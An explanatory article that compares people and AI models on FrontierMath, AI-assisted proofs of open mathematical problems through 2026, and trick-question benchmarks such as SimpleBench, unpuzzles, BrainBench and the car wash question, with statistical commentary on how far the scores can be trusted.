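In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample of the problems reviewed a second time and estimated that about one in 20 contained an error, but the true rate was much higher. On May 11, 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After a human review, the June 12 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced a second version of the benchmark that fixed "small but critical errors" in 42% of the original problems.

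According to the list of changes in *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. Of these, 295 are in Tiers 1 to 3, the levels the competition used. The other 43 are in Tier 4, a set of exceptionally difficult problems.

The 23 competition problems came from the original version. At the average rate, about ten of them would have had errors, although the list of changes doesn't show which ones. A wrong official answer lowers scores because a person or model that solves the problem correctly gets no credit.

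The flawed problems were probably among the 15 that nobody solved, since a correct solution would have been very unlikely to match the writer's wrong answer. If ten of those 15 were flawed and Epoch AI had left them out, the average team would have solved about 34% of the remaining 13 problems and o4-mini 38%, while 62% would have been solved by at least one team. The order would be the same, and o4-mini would still lead the average team by less than one problem.

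A proper correction could change the order, however. Some of the answers marked wrong in 2025 may have been right, and only marking all of them again would show whether more of those came from the teams or from the model. Flawed problems also hurt the teams more than the model, because a team that spent an hour on a problem with a wrong official answer had an hour less for the others, while the model started afresh on each problem. After the audit, the results still support the conclusion that people and o4-mini were roughly level, but not a claim that either side was slightly ahead.

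### From under 2% to 98%

Every model scored higher on the corrected benchmark, but the ranking hardly changed. The table combines scores from both versions, so small differences between rows mean little.

| Date | Model | Problems | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | Best of six models | Original benchmark | Under 2 |
| 2025 | o4-mini | Original benchmark | 19 |
| Early 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Tier 4 | Under 10 |
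| June 2026 | GPT-5.5 | Tier 4, corrected | About 75 |
| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Tier 4, corrected | 88 |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Tier 4, corrected | 97.6 |

The figures for Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. The corrections can't explain most of the rise in Tier 4 scores. They affected 19 of the tier's original 50 problems, so a model that could solve every problem would still have scored around 62% on the uncorrected set.

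Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that by October 2025, 57% of the problems had been solved by at least one model. This is the same generous way of counting used for the mathematicians, but the models had far more than eight attempts. If most of the errors made the official answer wrong, though, only about 58% of the original problems had a correct official answer, and the models had together already solved almost every problem for which they could get credit.

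In September 2026, OpenAI compared GPT-6 Astra with earlier models on the corrected Tier 4. Two of the 43 problems are public, and the scores are consistent with a test on the other 41. On that basis, Astra solved 40 (97.6%), Anthropic's Fable 5 solved 36 (87.8%), and OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved 34 (83.0%). OpenAI's access to some of the FrontierMath problems could have helped its own models, but it can't explain the high scores in general, because Anthropic had no such access and Fable 5 missed only five.

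There seems to be no human baseline for Tier 4. The 2025 competition suggests that a single team would do badly, since no team had experts in even four fields or solved most of the problems from the easier tiers. But mathematicians as a whole must be able to solve the Tier 4 problems, because someone had to work out each official answer. A benchmark with known answers can therefore show that a model does better than any one person or team, but only unsolved problems can show that it does better than all mathematicians together.

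### Open problems that AI settled in 2026

In February 2026, mathematicians organized a challenge called First Proof, with ten research questions unlikely to be in any model's training data. Entrants had a week to get answers from their AI systems. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that the models solved more than half, with varying amounts of human help. The best model got six or seven out of ten basically right on a second batch in June (Howlett, 2026, *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet*).

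By then, models had begun to settle well-known open problems. Romero (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, describes the results from May to August. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur among n points in a plane. Mathematicians had generally believed that the largest possible number of pairs of points at the same distance grows only a little faster than n. The model found an infinite family of arrangements in which the number of pairs exceeds n by a factor of a fixed power of n.

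In July, OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra proved the 50-year-old cycle double cover conjecture in about an hour. The conjecture states that if a network stays connected when any single link is removed, some set of loops covers every link exactly twice.

On July 19, Claude Fable 5 disproved the 87-year-old Jacobian conjecture. The conjecture is about polynomial functions that take several numbers and return equally many. Calculus provides a test for whether such a function can be reversed near any given point, and the conjecture was that passing the test in its strictest form guarantees a polynomial formula for reversing the function everywhere. A single function that passes the test but can't be reversed is enough to disprove it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic and Harvard, posted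 the result and that several independent mathematicians verified it. Terence Tao, a Fields Medal winner, thought it highly unlikely that brute force alone would have found the example.

In September, OpenAI announced that an internal model had settled the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether a fluid flow that starts out smooth must stay smooth. The answer is that the equations for fluid motion can break down. The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Scientific American reported that it was only the second to be solved.

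The credit is disputed. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. Computational Complexity's *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) notes that Buckmaster and Alpöge were building on a program that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had started.

Both groups wrote proofs in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. This removes the main weakness of FrontierMath, where a model can get credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

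The most famous of these problems is the Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859. Prime numbers become rarer as numbers get larger, and a formula estimates how many there are up to any given point. The hypothesis puts a tight limit on how far the true count can differ from that estimate. On November 20, Alpöge announced that he and Claude had found a proof, which he released as 17 million lines of Lean. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, reports that independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers the next day and found every step valid.

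By Alpöge's account, the Riemann proof was a collaboration. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting toward one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late in the argument. The proof needed a specialist to decide where to look, whereas Fable found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture after Alpöge gave it the problem.

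### Daniel Litt's forecasts and what is still uneven

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, follows AI closely and has often been skeptical about it. In July 2025, models reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students. Litt wrote at the time that an AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis was "obviously not" on the horizon (quoted in Willison, 2025).

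In January 2026, Litt said on Epoch AI's podcast that he thought the hardest problems AI could solve were about as hard as a contest problem that a strong student might solve in a couple of hours. When he asked models for ideas about open problems, the replies were almost always nonsense. He found them useful for inequalities and other work where they could run code, but "just not that good" in algebraic geometry and number theory. He predicted that AI would not solve any Millennium problem autonomously in the next ten years, and gave a 15% chance that anyone would prove the Riemann hypothesis in that time.

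The forecasts did not hold for long. The result about distances came four months later, OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof in the eighth month, and a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in less than ten months. The Jacobian conjecture belongs to algebraic geometry and the Riemann hypothesis to number theory, the two fields in which Litt had found models weak. His prediction about Millennium problems included the word "autonomously", and the Riemann proof was not autonomous. Whether the Navier–Stokes proof was depends on how much OpenAI's work owed to other people's methods.

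In March 2025, Litt gave three-to-one odds against AI being able, by 2030, to autonomously produce papers as good as the best few of 2025 at a similar cost to human experts. In February 2026, Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026) quoted him as saying "I now expect to lose this bet".

Other people were also too cautious. In August 2026, Anthropic described how Claude had failed to prove the Riemann hypothesis but had found a new result on a related question. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic’s AI didn’t just solve math’s hardest problem* said the hypothesis was no closer to a solution than a week earlier. Alpöge announced the proof about three months later.

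Some of Litt's observations have held up better. In January he said that models had not made an interesting new definition, proposed an important conjecture or built a theory. *Daniel Litt* (Li and Litt, 2026), a conversation from September, returns to the subject after the summer's results. Litt was impressed by the result on distances, but still thought that models struggled with intuition, building theories and finding the right questions. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said in August that the model behind ten of the company's new results wasn't building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting new conjectures.

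Progress on open problems is also patchy. The July 31 issue of Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a set of 50 problems that professionals had seriously tried and failed to solve, of which AI had solved three. It noted that even the most impressive AI results up to then had applied known techniques.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) covers 68 problems that were open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, the mathematician who runs a website on Erdős's problems, chose them for being difficult and interesting. A model can try each problem only once, spending at most $300 and 72 hours on it, and must write a complete proof in Lean. By October 29, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68. Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs.

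Models also resemble each other more than mathematicians do. In Epoch AI's early tests on the 2025 competition problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved the same five as o4-mini. Litt observed in January that the leading models tended to solve many of the same problems on benchmarks in general. He suggested thinking of a model as one mathematician with particular strengths, and there were only three or four such models. If that is still true, the other leading models are more likely to fail on a problem when one does, and people with different ways of thinking would have an advantage on such problems.

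Mathematicians increasingly work with models. According to Epoch AI's summaries, 25% of new mathematics preprints in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

Understanding the results can take longer than finding them. Tao worked through the Jacobian example at length, with help from GPT-5.6, to explain why it works. Nobody has yet done the same for the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt at a version for human readers ran to more than 250,000 pages, which he called an "unreadable travesty of slop". In January, Litt expected a proof to require mathematical objects and theories that didn't exist yet. Until someone can explain the 17 million lines, it will be hard to tell whether Claude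 and Alpöge invented any new objects or theories.

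## Trick questions put to people and models, 2023 to 2026

Trick questions don't require the specialist training behind those proofs, but in 2023 they fooled both people and language models. Peinl and Wirth (2023), in *Evaluation of Medium-Large Language Models at Zero-Shot Closed Book Generative Question Answering*, tested both on 110 questions at Hof University of Applied Sciences in Germany. The test included trick questions, word puzzles, metaphors, everyday physics and a little arithmetic. In one puzzle, purple stands for a car and red for a roof, and the task is to work out what is left when the red part is taken away from purple.

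The 87 participants were students and university staff with a median age of 23. None was a native speaker of English, but all knew it well enough to study in it. Each person filled in one of four questionnaires, so nobody saw all 110 questions. Half of the participants finished within 15.5 minutes. Peinl and Wirth gave the full set to more than 50 models, mostly open-weight models with fewer than 100 billion parameters, and marked the answers by hand.

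People averaged 70.1%, below the expected score of around 90%. ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5, scored 60.9%, and the best open model, Airoboros 33B, scored 71.8%. Medium-sized models averaged 35.3%.

Airoboros beat people by about two questions. It was the best of more than 50 models, and the top score in such a large field nearly always includes some luck. A version with about twice as many parameters scored 65.5%. People beat ChatGPT by about ten questions, so that lead is more likely to be real.

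Peinl and Wirth give no separate score for the trick questions, but they report how people did on a few. One is a version of an old riddle about an electric train, which usually gives the directions of the train and the wind and asks which way the smoke blows. Only 26% of people noticed that an electric train makes no smoke, and none of the open models did. Only 5% of people noticed that a car with a top speed of 120 km/h can't accelerate to 200 km/h, but 75% noticed that bamboo with a maximum height of 20 meters will never reach 30 meters, although the catch is the same.

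If equal numbers of people answered each of the four questionnaires, about 22 people saw each question, so 26% is about six people and 5% is one. These percentages are therefore very rough, but the difference between the car and bamboo questions is too large to be chance. It suggests that small changes in subject or wording affect how many people a trick question fools.

Peinl and Wirth took the trick questions from the internet, so some of them were probably in the models' training data. The models still did badly. People and models also made many of the same mistakes. In one question, X stood for a man, Y for a woman and x for a boy, so XYxx was a family with two boys. Some people and some models interpreted it as a transgender person.

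### Three kinds of trick

Later tests use three main kinds of trick, and people and models are not equally vulnerable to them:

- **Misleading cue:** something in the wording invites a habit or a calculation that gives the wrong answer. The bat-and-ball problem from the Cognitive Reflection Test and the car wash question both work this way.
- **Altered famous puzzle:** the question closely resembles a well-known puzzle, but a small change gives it a different and usually simpler answer.
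- **False premise or popular misconception:** the question assumes something untrue, as the electric train riddle does, or many people believe a wrong answer to it.

An altered puzzle mainly misleads someone who remembers the solution to the original, and language models remember far more puzzles than people do. People get questions about misconceptions wrong because they believe the misconceptions, while models get them wrong because people have written the misconceptions down so often.

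The best-known test of misconceptions is *TruthfulQA*, which Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans released in 2021. It has 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a false belief, such as what happens to you if you eat watermelon seeds (they pass through your digestive system). People answered 94% of the questions they tried truthfully, compared with 58% for the best model, a version of GPT-3. Within a family of models, the larger ones were usually less truthful. Larger models are better at predicting human text, which can make them more likely to repeat myths that are common in it.

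Further training soon weakened the link between a model's size and its score. In a later evaluation that Peinl and Wirth cite, T0++, which has about 11 billion parameters and was trained on many different tasks, came third on TruthfulQA and beat every larger model except GPT-3. The questions and reference answers have been public since 2021, so recent models may have seen them in training, which makes their scores hard to interpret.

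### SimpleBench and the ice cubes

SimpleBench can be used to track the gap between people and models over two years. According to Epoch AI's *SimpleBench*, the benchmark has 213 multiple-choice questions that test common sense about space, time and social situations, along with trick questions. Each question has six options, so random guessing would score about 17%. A model answers every question five times, and its score is its average accuracy. Its instructions are to choose the most realistic answer and, unless it is one of OpenAI's reasoning models, to think step by step.

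Most of the questions are private, which limits contamination, but ten are public. In one of these, reprinted with its answer in Artificial Analysis' *Public Simple Bench Questions*, Beth puts four ice cubes in a frying pan at the start of the first minute, five at the start of the second, some more at the start of the third and none in the fourth. She adds an average of five cubes a minute while the pan is frying a crispy egg. The task is to choose how many whole ice cubes are in the pan at the end of the third minute from the options 30, 0, 20, 10, 11 and 5.

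The right answer is 0, because a pan that is frying an egg is hot and the cubes melt. Even the cubes added in the third minute have had a minute to melt, and a partly melted cube is no longer whole. Someone who treats the question as arithmetic can pick 11 or 20 instead. If Beth added x cubes in the third minute, the average gives (4 + 5 + x + 0)/4 = 5, so x = 11, and adding up all the cubes gives 20.

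The algebra is correct but irrelevant to the answer. The egg is in the question only to show when the average applies, so a reader who is busy with the numbers can easily miss that the pan is hot. In another public question, from SimpleBench's *Try Yourself*, a juggler throws a blue ball one meter into the air and a purple ball two meters, then carefully climbs a tall ladder with a balloon on her head. The reader has to say where the purple ball is in relation to the blue one. Both balls landed long before she reached the top, so neither is higher.

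### Model scores from 2024 to 2026

When SimpleBench came out in 2024, *Simple Bench* reported that people scored 90% or more and that the best models got less than half the questions right. The human baseline turned out to be 83.7%, the average of nine people. The table gives some of the models' scores. The figures up to November 2025 come from SimpleBench's own leaderboard.

| Model | Date | Score (%) |
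|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 17.8 |
| o1-preview | September 2024 | 41.7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | February 2025 | 46.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 62.4 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 76.4 |
| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 81.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 83.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September 2026 | 86.5 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | September 2026 | 86.6 |
| *Nine people* | | *83.7* |

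In 2024, GPT-4o did no better than random guessing, and the smaller GPT-4o mini did worse, scoring 10.7%. A model can only score that far below chance if something draws it to the wrong options, as the 11 and the 20 do in the ice-cube question.

Skill at mathematics did not reliably predict a model's score on SimpleBench. OpenAI's o4-mini, which matched teams of mathematicians on FrontierMath problems in 2025, scored 38.7%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an ordinary model from October 2024, scored 41.4%. Extended thinking also made little difference for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the only model the leaderboard lists both with and without it. The model scored 46.4% with extended thinking and 44.9% without.

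In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 took first place on SimpleBench from Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had scored 79.6%, according to Doroshenko's newsletter on AI leaderboards. The introduction on SimpleBench's website gives Fable's score as 81.9%. Tabbit, a browser company, recorded the September scores from the leaderboard on September 8 on its page *SimpleBench* (2026).

### How much the last few points mean

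In June 2026, the gap between people and the best model was 83.7 − 81.9 = 1.8 points. A test is a sample of all the questions its writers could have asked, so a score has a margin of error even when the marking is perfect. If a test-taker has a probability p of answering a question correctly, the standard error of the score on n questions is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

For Fable 5, p is 0.819 and n is 213, which gives a standard error of 0.026, or 2.6 points. Running the model five times on each question averages out the variation between runs, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

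The human score is less certain than the model's. According to Tabbit, nine people each answered 25 randomly chosen questions, so the baseline rests on about 225 answers. The same formula gives it a standard error of 2.5 points if all nine were equally able, which they surely weren't. If people's true scores typically differ from the average by 10 points, picking nine people adds an uncertainty of 10/√9, or about 3.3 points.

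Even without that addition, the two errors combine to √(2.6² + 2.5²), or about 3.6 points. People led Fable 5 by 1.8 points and trailed Fable 5.1 by 2.9 points, and both gaps are smaller than the combined error. The calculation is rough because people and models answered questions from the same set, so some of the luck in choosing the questions cancels out. But neither lead is large enough to show who is better.

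The baseline also depends on who the nine people were. They were native English speakers with at least high-school mathematics, and the organizers did not control for general reasoning ability. Students and staff in Hof, unpaid and working in a second language, scored 70.1% on questions whose writers expected 90%. The general public could well score lower than 83.7%, and people who enjoy puzzles would probably score higher. Epoch AI calls the 83.7% figure provisional.

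GPT-4o was 66 points behind the nine people in 2024, and o1-preview was 42 points behind. Both gaps are more than ten times the standard error, so none of this changes the comparison for these earlier models.

### Famous puzzles with the difficulty removed

SimpleBench's questions are new, while *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* (Malek, Ge and colleagues, July 2025) starts from 97 puzzles that appear all over the internet. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, edited each puzzle only as much as needed to make its answer obvious, and called the results "unpuzzles".

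One of the original puzzles is about an island with 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. Whenever two chameleons of different colors meet, both turn into the third color. The question is whether they can all end up the same color. At each meeting, two colors each lose one chameleon and the third gains two, so the difference between any two colors either stays the same or changes by three. For only one color to remain, the other two must both reach zero, so the difference between those two must be a multiple of three at the start. Here the differences are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

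The unpuzzle has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and after 15 meetings all 47 chameleons are maroon. The answer is therefore yes, and the argument about multiples of three is unnecessary. OpenAI's o1 used that argument, found nothing that ruled out an all-maroon island, and concluded that one was possible. Its answer did not include the pairing.

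| Model | Original puzzles (%) | Unpuzzles (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 79.4 | 17.5 |
| GPT-4o | 75.3 | 19.6 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.3 | 48.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 87.6 | 59.8 |
| o1 | 86.7 | 59.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8 | 62.9 |
| o3 | 87.6 | 74.2 |

All ten models in the study did worse on the easy versions than on the original puzzles. The reasoning models lost less than the others, and o3 lost the least, at 13 points. Four people read the models' solutions to find out what had gone wrong. In 40 of its 97 answers, Gemini 1.5 Pro was wrong and repeated the original puzzle's solution almost exactly, and o1 did so 22 times. Malek and colleagues called this "delirium".

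A model might fail an unpuzzle because it has memorized the original puzzle or because it is bad at easy problems. To test which, Malek and colleagues rewrote 64 of the unpuzzles with new settings and the same logic. In one, the chameleons became 31 Spurs fans, 31 Arsenal fans and 49 Chelsea fans, who switch to the third team whenever fans of two different teams meet. Every model did better on the rewritten versions. GPT-4o went from 33% to 52%, o1 from 50% to 59%, Gemini 2.5 Pro from 55% to 66% and o3 from 75% to 80%.

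These figures can't be compared with the ones in the table, because the marking must have been different. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved only 72% of the original versions of these 64 puzzles. Even if it had solved all of the other 33, its overall score would have been 81%, but the table lists 93.8%.

The improvement is good evidence that memory of the famous wording caused many of the errors. However, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash drafted the new versions and may have made some of them clearer, which could also explain the improvement. The researchers checked the drafts and edited them where necessary.

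Memory can't be the whole explanation, though, because GPT-4o still failed about half of the problems without the famous wording, and o3 failed a fifth. Either the models had trouble with simple problems of this kind, or some of the problems were less obvious than their writers thought. Scores from people would help settle this, but Malek and colleagues give none.

### Fourteen people on easy questions

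Williams and Huckle (2024), in *Easy Problems That LLMs Get Wrong*, wrote 30 questions, including altered puzzles, that an average adult should find easy. They tested seven models on them in April 2024. The best model, GPT-4 Turbo, scored 38%, and Gemini 1.0 Pro scored 16%. Fourteen people who took the test as an online quiz averaged 86%.

One question is based on the Monty Hall problem. In the original, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens one of the other two to show that it isn't there. The contestant may switch to the remaining door. Switching wins two times out of three, because the first choice is wrong two times out of three and the host has ruled out the other wrong door. In the altered version, the host opens no door and asks whether the contestant would like door 2 instead of door 1. Each door still has a one-in-three chance, so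 switching makes no difference. Claude 3 Opus identified this as the Monty Hall problem and answered that it is always better to switch.

Another question applies the same trick to an older puzzle about the weight of feathers. The options are one pound each of water and feathers, two pounds of bricks and three pounds of air, and the task is to pick the heaviest. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bricks. The mistake might come from partial recall of the older puzzle, the idea that air weighs nothing, or both, so the kinds of trick can be hard to tell apart.

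Williams and Huckle kept a question only if at least one of the models failed it, which biases the comparison against the models. The filter is mild, because a question that six of the seven models answered correctly would still pass, and it can explain only a small part of a 48-point gap. The marking was also strict. A model that gave the right answer with faulty reasoning got 60% or 80% of the marks, depending on how serious the fault was.

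Some of the models' errors came from unclear questions. When Williams and Huckle let the models ask clarifying questions and answered them, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 38% to 52% and Llama 3 70B's from 27% to 47%. Both still scored far below the fourteen people.

Altered puzzles may fool people too. Someone who has read about the Monty Hall problem could easily hear "three doors" and say "switch". The fourteen volunteers scored 86% on a mixture of questions, so we can't tell how they did on the altered puzzles alone. The only other people compared with models on this kind of trick are the five researchers who took the altered arithmetic problems of Ma and colleagues, and they were used to working carefully.

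### BrainBench in March 2026

The models in those studies date from 2025 or earlier. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) tested eight models, including several from early 2026, on 100 new questions. Tang sorted the questions into 20 groups of five by the mistake each invites. The models received each question on its own, without instructions or examples, and another language model marked their answers.

| Model | Right answers (%) | Questions right every time (%) |
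|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, with thinking | 80.3 | 74.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 74.3 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 70.7 | 63.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 39.7 | 24.0 |

The last column is lower because the models often answered a question correctly on one attempt and wrongly on another. Haiku was right 74.3% of the time but got only 58% of the questions right on every attempt.

Questions with a hidden constraint, an unstated condition that decides the answer, were among the hardest. In one, a boat needs repairs at a dock 100 meters along the shore, and its owner asks whether to walk or sail there. The answer is to sail, because the boat has to be at the dock. The eight models averaged 40% on the five questions of this type, and GPT-4o got none right. The models also averaged 40% on questions about what someone can see from a particular position.

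The best model, Claude Opus 4.6 with thinking, did much better on questions with false premises, answering all of them correctly. It also got every question about fast growth right, such as the one about lily pads that double each day. Lily-pad puzzles are common on the internet, and all eight models averaged 95% on the fast-growth questions.

Extended thinking raised the overall scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 by about three points each. Tang also reports larger effects within groups of questions, some of them negative. Thinking lowered GPT-5.4's score on everyday physics by 26.7 points, for example, and Tang suggests that the models reasoned their way out of good first answers. This is possible, but the samples are very small. Tang describes ten attempts per question, but the reported total of 300 answers per model and the group scores both fit three attempts. Each model would then have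 given 15 answers per group, and a drop of 26.7 points is four answers.

BrainBench has no human baseline. Tang designed the questions to be trivial for an adult, but writers of such questions tend to overestimate how well people will do, as happened with the Hof test and SimpleBench. If people scored in the mid-80s on BrainBench, they would be only a few points ahead of Opus 4.6.

Some of the official answers are debatable. One question asks whether a person whose internet connection is down should google the solution or call the provider, and the official answer is to call. Many people would google it on their phones with mobile data. On three of the 100 questions, every model failed every attempt. The models may share blind spots, or the official answers to those questions may be doubtful. The quickest way to find out would be to ask some people.

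### Reliability in late 2026

By the end of 2026, a model's occasional lapses had become more interesting than its average score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark from November 24, has 544 simple prompts, some with text only and some with pictures. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of a picture without steam rising from them. The prompts are grouped into 136 families of four closely related variants.

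The five best of the 18 models answered between 96% and 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. When models earned credit only for getting every prompt in a family right, the same five averaged 85.8%. Kelly and colleagues treat the difference as a weakness in reliability that ordinary scores don't show.

Much of that difference arises because a family counts as correct only if all four variants are answered correctly. A model that is right 97% of the time, with errors scattered at random, gets all four right with probability 0.97⁴, or about 89%. At 96% accuracy, the figure is 85%. The five models' family scores are therefore close to what random errors would produce. If the models had missed every variant in a few families and none in the rest, their family scores would have stayed near 97%. A person who made a careless mistake on three or four questions in a hundred would also lose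 credit for more than a tenth of the families.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers across the benchmark, and giving the models more time to think helped much less with pictures than with text.

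## The car wash question

A question that spread online in February 2026 has the same structure as the boat question in BrainBench. It began "I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50 meters away" and ended "Should I walk or drive?" The unstated constraint is that the car has to be at the car wash, so the right answer is to drive. *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality* (Jo, 2026) traces the question to a Mastodon user who got the answer "walk" from ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Mistral.

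Other people posted their own screenshots, often with different results. These screenshots can't show how often a model fails, and users' settings and saved memories may have affected some of them, as Felix Wunderlich points out in *About the AI Roundtable*. Wunderlich works with Opper, which sells developers access to many models through one service. He used that service to ask 53 models the question under the same conditions.

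### 53 models and 10,000 people

In *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models*, Wunderlich (2026) asked each model to choose "walk" or "drive" and write a reason, with no other instructions. On the first try, 11 models chose "drive" and 42 chose "walk". Wunderlich then asked every model ten more times.

| Right answers out of 10 | Models | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro, Grok-4 |
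| 7 or 8 | 3 | GPT-5, GLM-5 |
| 1 to 6 | 12 | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Kimi K2.5, GPT-OSS 120B |
| 0 | 33 | GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5, all Llama and Mistral models |

Altogether, 106 of the models' 530 answers (20%) were right. That average depends on which models Opper included, and the list mixed the best models of the time with old ones such as GPT-4o.

One try is weak evidence of whether a model can reliably answer the question. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and wrong all ten times afterward. It first recommended driving because walking burns calories, which people replace with food, and producing that food pollutes more than a 50-meter drive. In the later runs it made the same argument but concluded that walking was better. Ten tries aren't conclusive either, since a model that is right 75% of the time would get all ten right about 6% of the time.

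Chris Hay, a scientist at IBM, argues in IBM's *The viral “car wash” LLM challenge* that the models that fail are typically small or have "thinking" switched off. Opper's results only partly support this. Grok-4-1 was right eight times out of ten with reasoning and never without it. But Kimi K2 Thinking was right only twice, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, a small model, was right every time.

For a human baseline, the company Rapidata asked 10,000 people the same question with the same two choices, and 71.5% chose to drive. Seven of the 53 models did better, and GPT-5, with seven out of ten, did about as well.

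The margin of error for 10,000 people is less than one percentage point, so the doubts about the figure concern who answered and how. Rapidata shows short questions to people using mobile apps such as games, who can answer them instead of watching an advertisement. They gain nothing by answering correctly, and some may not read English well. Careless answers could explain all the errors only if 57% of the participants chose at random, since half of those would have picked "drive" by chance. That seems too high, so the short distance probably misled many people as well.

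Opper also has a commercial interest in models looking unreliable without help. Wunderlich's article recommends giving models more context and examples, which the company's software does. The company has published the data from every run, however, so anyone can check the counts.

A more serious objection is that the question is ambiguous. People rarely ask how to get somewhere when only one way makes sense, so a listener might assume that the car is already at the car wash or that someone else is bringing it. Some readers thought this explained why the models made mistakes and why 28.5% of people chose to walk.

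One of Jo's experiments tests part of this explanation. Jo told Claude Sonnet 4.5 that the user was at home with her Honda Civic parked in the driveway. The model gave the right answer in 6 of 20 tries, compared with none of 20 without any added instructions. Uncertainty about where the car is can therefore explain only some of the failures. The reasons the models gave also support this conclusion, since they were mostly about the short distance, fuel and the environment.

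### How distance competes with the constraint

A right answer doesn't reveal whether a model took the car into account. To find out, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, a study led from Carnegie Mellon University, varied the distance and watched how the preference for walking changed. They used seven open-weight models, five from the Qwen family and two from OpenAI's GPT-OSS family, because they could read the exact probabilities that these models assign to each answer. Their score for a question is

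s = log p(walk) − log p(drive).

A score of zero means the two answers are equally likely. A score of 2.2 means "walk" is about nine times as likely as "drive", and a negative score means "drive" is more likely.

With the car wash 100 meters away, six of the seven models favored walking in all six wordings of the question. They did almost as badly when the errand was to fill the tank at a gas station or replace a flat tire, and got 9 of 108 questions right across the three errands. The seventh model, GPT-OSS-120B, got 16 of 18 right.

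The researchers then placed the car wash, and separately a coffee shop, at 14 distances from 10 meters to 100 kilometers. Walking to the coffee shop makes sense when it is near, and driving makes sense when it is far. The right answer for the car wash is always to drive, so a model that fully applied the constraint would have a flat curve, with a negative score at every distance.

For all seven models, the car wash score fell as the distance grew, and its curve had much the same shape as the coffee shop's. The constraint only lowered the curve, by an average of 2.0 to 10.1 points depending on the model.

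| Model | Coffee shop, score at 10 m | Car wash, score at 10 m | Distance at which it first favors driving to the coffee shop | Distance at which it first favors driving to the car wash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 26.7 | 12.8 | 10 km | 1 km |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.8 | 5.0 | 1 km | 200 m |
| Qwen3-32B | 8.4 | 4.9 | 5 km | 2 km |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 4.6 | 2.7 | Never | 3 km |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.9 | −2.1 | 500 m | 10 m |

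At 10 meters, the constraint lowered Qwen3-32B's score by 3.5 points and GPT-OSS-120B's by 3.0, but Qwen3-32B still gave the wrong answer. GPT-OSS-120B was right because it barely favored walking to begin with, even to a coffee shop 10 meters away, so a small drop was enough to change its answer.

Li and colleagues call the shift roughly constant, which is only loosely true. For Qwen3-8B, the gap between the curves was 8.8 points at 10 meters but averaged 4.9 over all distances. The correlations they report, from 0.80 to 0.97 for the car wash, measure how similar the curves' shapes are, and can be high even if the gap narrows. None of the curves was flat, which is stronger evidence that distance still influenced the models when it should have been irrelevant.

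The researchers added the word "Final:" after the question and compared the probabilities of the next word, so the method captures a model's first reaction, without a chain of thought. GPT-OSS-120B favored driving in all six wordings under these conditions, but it was right only once in ten tries in Opper's test, where it had to write a reason. Neither result measures the model's general ability on such questions.

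### Questions in pairs

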